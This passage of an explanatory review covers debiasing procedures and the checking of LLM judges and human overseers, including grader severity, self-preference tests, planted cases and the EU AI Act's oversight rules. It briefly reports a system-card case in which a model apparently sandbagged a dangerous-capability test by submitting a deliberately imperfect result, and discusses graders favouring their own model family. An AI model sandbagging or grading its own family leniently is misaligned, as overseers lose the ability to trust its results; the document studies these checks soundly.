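| Deaths within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
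| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

Neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths like the one Haynes and colleagues observed, but not a reduction of up to about 20%. A reduction of that size would easily justify a few minutes per operation, so the Ontario result is stronger evidence against the early claims than against using checklists.

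The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a team can complete the form without stopping to talk. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may train their staff and adapt the list, while mandatory reporting gives hospitals a reason to get the forms completed. This explanation fits both results, but the Ontario study included no observation of operating rooms, so it cannot confirm it.

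A randomised trial had more favourable results. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting for it served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this decrease was not statistically significant. A good checklist can apparently prevent complications when staff actually use it, but ordering them to use one may not be enough.

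The surgical checklist also differs from the other procedures here because many of its items are actions. A team that has forgotten the antibiotics gives them on reaching that item, but an item such as "consider the evidence" gives no such help to an analyst who has misjudged the evidence.

### Considering the opposite

Some instructions about how to think do reduce bias, at least in the laboratory. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally find the study that supports their view more convincing and become more extreme after reading both. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. But the bias disappeared among participants told to ask themselves at each step whether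 they would have rated the study as highly if it had produced the opposite result.

The successful instruction gave participants a specific comparison to make. Those told to "be unbiased" had to find their own errors, and participants who thought they were already objective saw none to correct. Both groups knew that the researchers wanted a fair assessment, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

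Asking people to think of more alternatives can increase bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), studied hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it was predictable. People who had to list ten ways the event could have turned out differently showed more of the bias than those who had to list two. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that no other outcome was likely. Having someone else supply the opposing case does not guarantee better verdicts either. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, reading an AI's arguments for both answers produced no clear improvement in overall accuracy.

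### Training that lasts and transfers

Considering the opposite requires a prompt at each decision. Training could remove that need if people learned to correct themselves. *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), by Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, tested a single training session with either an educational video or a computer game that gave players practice and personal feedback. Each version covered three biases, such as confirmation bias or anchoring. The game reduced scores on tests of these biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The video reduced them by at least 19% both times.

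The effect therefore lasts for a couple of months, but the tests asked about the biases participants had just studied. People could learn to recognise that kind of question without changing how they make decisions at work.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge studied 290 graduate students who played a debiasing training game as part of their course. The students also solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and were not told that it was connected to the training. The case made it easy to accept a favourable conclusion without looking for data that would refute it. Students who played the game before solving the case were less likely to choose the bad option than those who played it afterwards.

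This is better evidence of transfer, but students' timetables determined who trained first, so assignment was not random. The case was also a classroom exercise designed so that confirmation bias led to the wrong answer, so the study could not show whether training makes people doubt sound conclusions. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet reviewed the field in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021) and found a dozen suitable studies, only one of which tested transfer. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to expect real decisions to improve substantially.

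### Withholding, independence and reasoning steps

These procedures mainly work by withholding information, requiring judgements that are independent of one another, or simply prescribing how to think or what to check.

| Procedure | Withholds information | Requires independent judgements | Prescribes steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Sometimes | Partly, by rating answers separately | Yes |
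| Mediating assessments | From each assessor | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential unmasking | Yes | Partly, by fixing the first record | Yes |
| Competing hypotheses | No | No | Yes |
| Surgical checklist | No | No | Yes, many of them actions |
| Considering the opposite | No | No | Yes |
| Debiasing training | No | No | Teaches them |

One might expect the first two kinds to be more dependable, because they do not rely on people noticing or resisting their own biases. For example, an examiner who never hears about a confession cannot be swayed by it, but an analyst can fill in a table of hypotheses and still favour the one they started with.

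The evidence supports this most clearly for independent judgements. Mandel and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because the researchers measured the effects of both the reasoning technique and averaging with the same analysts and the same problem. The technique slightly lowered accuracy, while adjusting and averaging the answers greatly improved it. Schmidt and Zimmerman's calculation about multiple interviews is consistent with this result.

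The argument for withholding information is strong in theory but has less evidence behind it. Experiments show that case information can change examiners' verdicts, and hiding it must prevent that, but how many errors this avoids in practice is unknown. Withholding also does harm whenever the hidden information would have helped and nobody else takes it into account later. In a criminal case the court can do that, but an analyst who works alone has nobody else to combine the evidence.

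Results vary most for prescribed steps. Analysing competing hypotheses produced poor results, but considering the opposite removed a bias that a general appeal for objectivity did not reduce. The successful steps tend to be specific and easy to carry out, such as asking one question about a study or confirming that a patient has received antibiotics. But this pattern comes from comparing different professions, tasks and measures of success. No trial described here randomly assigned people to all three kinds of procedure.

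The procedures also address different errors. Averaging would not help if all the analysts neglected how common each tribe was. Asking people to consider the opposite does address such shared errors, but only when someone has correctly identified the opposite.

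## Evidence from oversight in use

Trials of structured judgement compare verdicts with outcomes or known answers, but working overseers seldom have either. A developer may have a million grades from an LLM judge and a few hundred from people without knowing which are right. The developer can use these grades to see whether one grader is harsher than another, has changed over time, or treats one model's answers differently from the rest, but can't tell which grader is right unless someone establishes the correct answer in at least some cases.

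### Regression on grades

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, analyse such records with regression, which splits each grade into contributions from several causes. A simple version is:

grade = overall average + quality of the model + leniency of the grader + extra for this pair of grader and model + random error

Suppose judges A and B come from the same families as models A and B, and both judges grade both models' answers to the same questions. These are the average grades:

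| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Judge B | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Judge A is one point more lenient on average, which does not affect a comparison of the two models. But Judge A puts model A ahead by 1.5 points, while Judge B puts it ahead by only 0.5. The one-point difference is the total amount by which the two judges favour their own families, and it could come from either judge or both. A third judge from an unrelated family would help to settle this. If it also put model A ahead by 0.5 points, the whole difference would be due to Judge A. Even then, as in other tests of self-preference, Judge A might score model A's answers higher because they meet standards the family shares, rather than because a model from its family wrote them.

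Real grades are usually whole numbers, and the step from 4 to 5 may not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. Dubois and colleagues therefore use ordered logistic regression, which places each answer on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the points where one grade gives way to the next. An answer's position on that scale is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here "grader" is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for a person, so the two differ by 2β₁. If β₁ is −0.5, the judge is one unit lower than a person, which multiplies its odds of giving any particular grade or higher by e⁻¹, or 0.37. If a person has a 50% chance of giving 7 or higher, the judge has a 27% chance.

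The regression also helps to explain low agreement between graders. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, meaning the graders agreed less than would be expected by chance. When they subtracted each grader's estimated leniency and recalculated alpha, it rose substantially. The graders had mostly ranked the answers alike but differed in how leniently they scored, and a developer can correct a constant difference. All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges.

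Regression is less reliable for features that may affect quality. If longer answers get higher grades, the judge may have a length bias, or longer answers may be better. It is more informative to add a term for how much more the judge rewards length than people do, but this assumes that people value length correctly. A perturbation test avoids that assumption by changing only the length.

### Judges that rank alike and grade differently

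*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured leniency in real LLM judges. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher who registered the hypotheses before collecting data. Twelve judges each scored 977 essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays were practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The table compares five of the judges' scores with the essays' existing human scores.

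| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe of the twelve judges were 219 points apart, but all twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 100 points from every essay's score does not change a judge's correlation, so a developer who chose judges by correlation would miss the largest difference between them, which is severity. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but its scores were 147 points below the human scores.

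People also differ in severity, but trained people seem to differ much less. On four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33% of it. Comparing the range across eleven judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges. Rewording the rubric considerably changed the order of the English judges from lenient to severe, so a developer can't look up a judge's severity in someone else's study.

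Severity matters most where a score has to pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human score but failed under Nova Lite, a severe judge. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores using 100 human-marked essays cut that share to 10%, but another 16% of all the essays then passed despite failing human scores. About a quarter of the verdicts therefore still disagreed with the human scores, which came from online marking services and contain errors. A single adjustment also can't correct a judge whose severity varies with essay quality. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, while on another the pattern was reversed.

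AI judges differ in severity when they assess safety, as well as when they grade essays. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored 2,904 records of coding sessions on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had planted failures in the sessions, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions. Some models systematically gave more severe scores than others. If every session scored above 7 were sent to a person, the number sent would therefore depend on which model did the scoring.

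### Scores that move together

Rubrics often have separate scores for several criteria, but a halo effect can make one score influence the others. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between criteria in judges' verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of chatbot answers. A safety judge with this bias might rate an answer as more honest because it is polite. But good answers are often good in several ways, so a high correlation does not prove a halo effect.

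Sunkavalli tried to allow for this by removing the part of each score that the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity could explain, then correlating what was left. In the planned analysis, judges appeared to have at least as much halo as trained people. But that analysis compared judges scoring Portuguese essays with people scoring English ones. When the judges scored the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, none showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The earlier result apparently came from the difference between the tasks. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16 among the cheaper judges.

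### When the judge is updated

Providers often replace a model with a newer version, and a developer who switches to the new version as a judge may get harsher or more lenient scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity differed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that changed judges between two years could see its pupils' scores rise or fall sharply even if their writing had not changed.

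A developer can detect such shifts without knowing the correct scores by having the old and new judges grade the same set of cases. If the differences between the two judges' scores have a standard deviation of 80 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a margin of error of about ±37 points. This is small enough to reveal a shift of 133 points but not the smallest shift in the study, which was 19 points. Sunkavalli estimated that 20 essays would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and that detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

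The shift does not show whether the new judge is better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges had less position and length bias but still had some. Developers therefore need to regrade old results before comparing them with new ones. Changes to the test raise the same problem. In September, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions. It also corrected the HealthBench results after finding a misconfiguration, which checking the grader alone might not have revealed.

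### Comparing judges with experts

When experts have graded a sample, a developer can measure a judge's error as well as its severity. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, did this for five models on school essays, biology answers, an agent's attempts to order DNA and the harmful requests in HarmBench. It measured error as the average distance between the judge's grade and the human grade, as a percentage of the scale.

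With the simplest method, which gave the judge the original rubric in one prompt, GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench was 10%. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria raised the error to 24%, and having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail raised it to 44%. Four of the five models had almost exactly the same error with the rewritten rubric, which suggests that they were giving nearly every answer the same score. The result is therefore stronger evidence that untested rubrics can fail than that detailed rubrics are bad. The weights of the sub-criteria also came from artificial examples, which may not have resembled the real answers.

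On the biology answers, GPT-4.1's error was 12%, compared with 19% for three research assistants without advanced training in biology. In a simple regression, GPT-4.1's advantage was 5.3 points and statistically significant. When Dev and colleagues added a term for each individual grader, it fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. The second figure compares GPT-4.1 with a single baseline grader, who seems to have been unusually accurate. With only three people, the study is weak evidence about non-experts in general.

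An average distance also mixes bias with noise, so a validation report should include the average signed difference, which shows whether the judge tends to score high or low.

### Planted cases, repeats and second readers

Organisations that rely on people to spot rare dangers have long mixed known cases into their ordinary work. At many airports, software adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener whether they caught it. The share of these planted weapons that screeners catch is an estimate of their sensitivity, which can't be calculated from ordinary records because nobody knows how many real weapons got through.

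In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%, with no increase in false alarms. The session differed from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a test in which half the cases had cancer would have made the radiologists look much better at finding cancer than they were at work.

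The dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its 1,053 professional testers were also planted cases. A company could run the same kind of test on its own staff, provided that the software blocks the planted command whatever the reviewer decides. A precise estimate would take time, since 50 planted cases give a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points on a detection rate of 70%. The result would also apply only to dangers like the planted ones, because reviewers who catch every command that deletes a database may still miss a subtle change to a security setting.

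Repeating a case without telling the reviewer measures noise but not bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), for example, reports that two LLM judges in production use had a reliability above 0.95 when they regraded the same material, but also had severe position bias.

A blind second review, in which another person judges the case without seeing the first verdict, can reveal missed cases. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts and an investigation confirms every danger they flag. The first finds 60, the second finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If that is the second reviewer's detection rate for all the dangers, there are 75:

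estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

Together the two reviewers found 70 cases, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss cases independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Showing the second reviewer the first reviewer's verdict can also make the estimate too low.

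### How developers check their graders

Anthropic often has Claude models grade transcripts of other Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether this makes the grades too lenient. A weaker model produced transcripts of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. In the prompt, Anthropic told each grader either that Claude had written the transcript or that another company's model had. The grader then scored how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale.

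Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it believed Claude was the author, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

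The real author was the same in every case, so the test isolates the effect of the name. By design, it does not measure any favouritism that arises when a grader recognises writing like its own. This is a serious gap because Claude models read text by other Claude models in ordinary grading, and in Ansari and colleagues' study, the judges of medical answers favoured their own answers without seeing any names.

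The same card describes how Anthropic used a model grader and a researcher to check whether Mythos Preview had sandbagged, or deliberately done badly, on tests of dangerous abilities. Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging and anything else of concern. The researcher then read the twenty transcripts, or parts of them, that scored above a low threshold and judged that one showed possible sandbagging. In it, Mythos Preview had found the answers to its task and submitted a less than perfect result, apparently to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to look less capable.

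This review shows how many of the grader's alarms were justified but not how many cases it missed. To estimate the number of missed cases, someone would have to read a random sample of the roughly 980 transcripts it did not flag. If a person read 100 and found no sandbagging, the true rate across all 980 could still be as high as 3%, or about 29 transcripts. The choice of grader also matters, because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models that had favoured transcripts with Claude's name on them.

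### Evaluators from one family

Critics have objected to how much of this work Claude models do. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi reports that one of AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's main concerns about that model's release was that Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models did so much of the evaluation. Under time pressure, Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post claims that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

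Opus 4.6 graded how well Mythos Preview followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that a model that reasons like its grader may get good scores for that reason alone. But it does not consider this a large influence, and cites the tests of self-preference as support. Anthropic also had outside groups, including government organisations, test the model, so its conclusions do not rest on Claude graders alone.

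The self-preference tests answer only part of the criticism. They show that telling Opus 4.6 that Claude wrote a transcript barely changes the grade, but they cannot detect errors that Claude models share. If every Claude model tended to overlook a certain kind of deception, a Claude grader would overlook it in transcripts from any company, and the test would show no difference. Finding such an error requires a grader with different blind spots, such as a person or a model from another family, to grade the same cases.

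Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026), in *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, suggest a rule for when to seek such a second opinion. They studied models that check what other models have extracted from research papers. Under their rule, developers should first measure how much a judge's scores vary when it grades the same material again. If the effect of being from the same family as the model being judged is larger than this variation, a person or a judge from another family should settle the matter. In their data, the effect clearly exceeded the variation for three of the five models whose work was checked. The rule would not detect a shared mistake that a judge makes equally about every model's work.

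### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Companies must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and remain aware that they themselves may be prone to automation bias.

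These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act makes a system's provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the workplace where people use the system. A provider can add an on-screen warning, for example, but can't control how much time a caseworker has for each file. They also note that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish what an overseer was aware of. They question whether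 the law should require awareness alone instead of regulating the risk of bias directly, and propose that technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI.

Two experiments give some support to their doubt about awareness. Telling people to be objective did not reduce the bias in Lord, Lepper and Preston's study of views on the death penalty, and briefing people about manipulative chatbots had no significant effect in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is a rule about procedure, so an inspector can check whether an organisation follows it. However, the two verdicts may not be independent if the second person knows the first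 one's answer.

### Human review of government algorithms

Records from public services show that human review sometimes works. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives its child-welfare hotline staff a computer-generated risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with those the software should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had some basis for disagreeing because they could draw on the call and other records. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the intended score, which can itself misjudge a child's risk.

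Overrides can also introduce bias. Under Kentucky law, the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores is release without money bail. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A high override rate is therefore not proof of good oversight. A low rate can also occur without automation bias, because a good reviewer will seldom overrule an algorithm that is nearly always right.

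It is hard to judge whether overrides are correct, because the decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a trial in Wisconsin that randomly determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. This made the two groups of cases comparable, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of the decisions despite the missing outcomes. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's bail decisions, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

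Green is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the presence of a human reviewer can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. The Allegheny results suggest that the first conclusion is too sweeping, at least where staff have information of their own. But his remedy does not depend on people always failing. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of human oversight works before relying on it.
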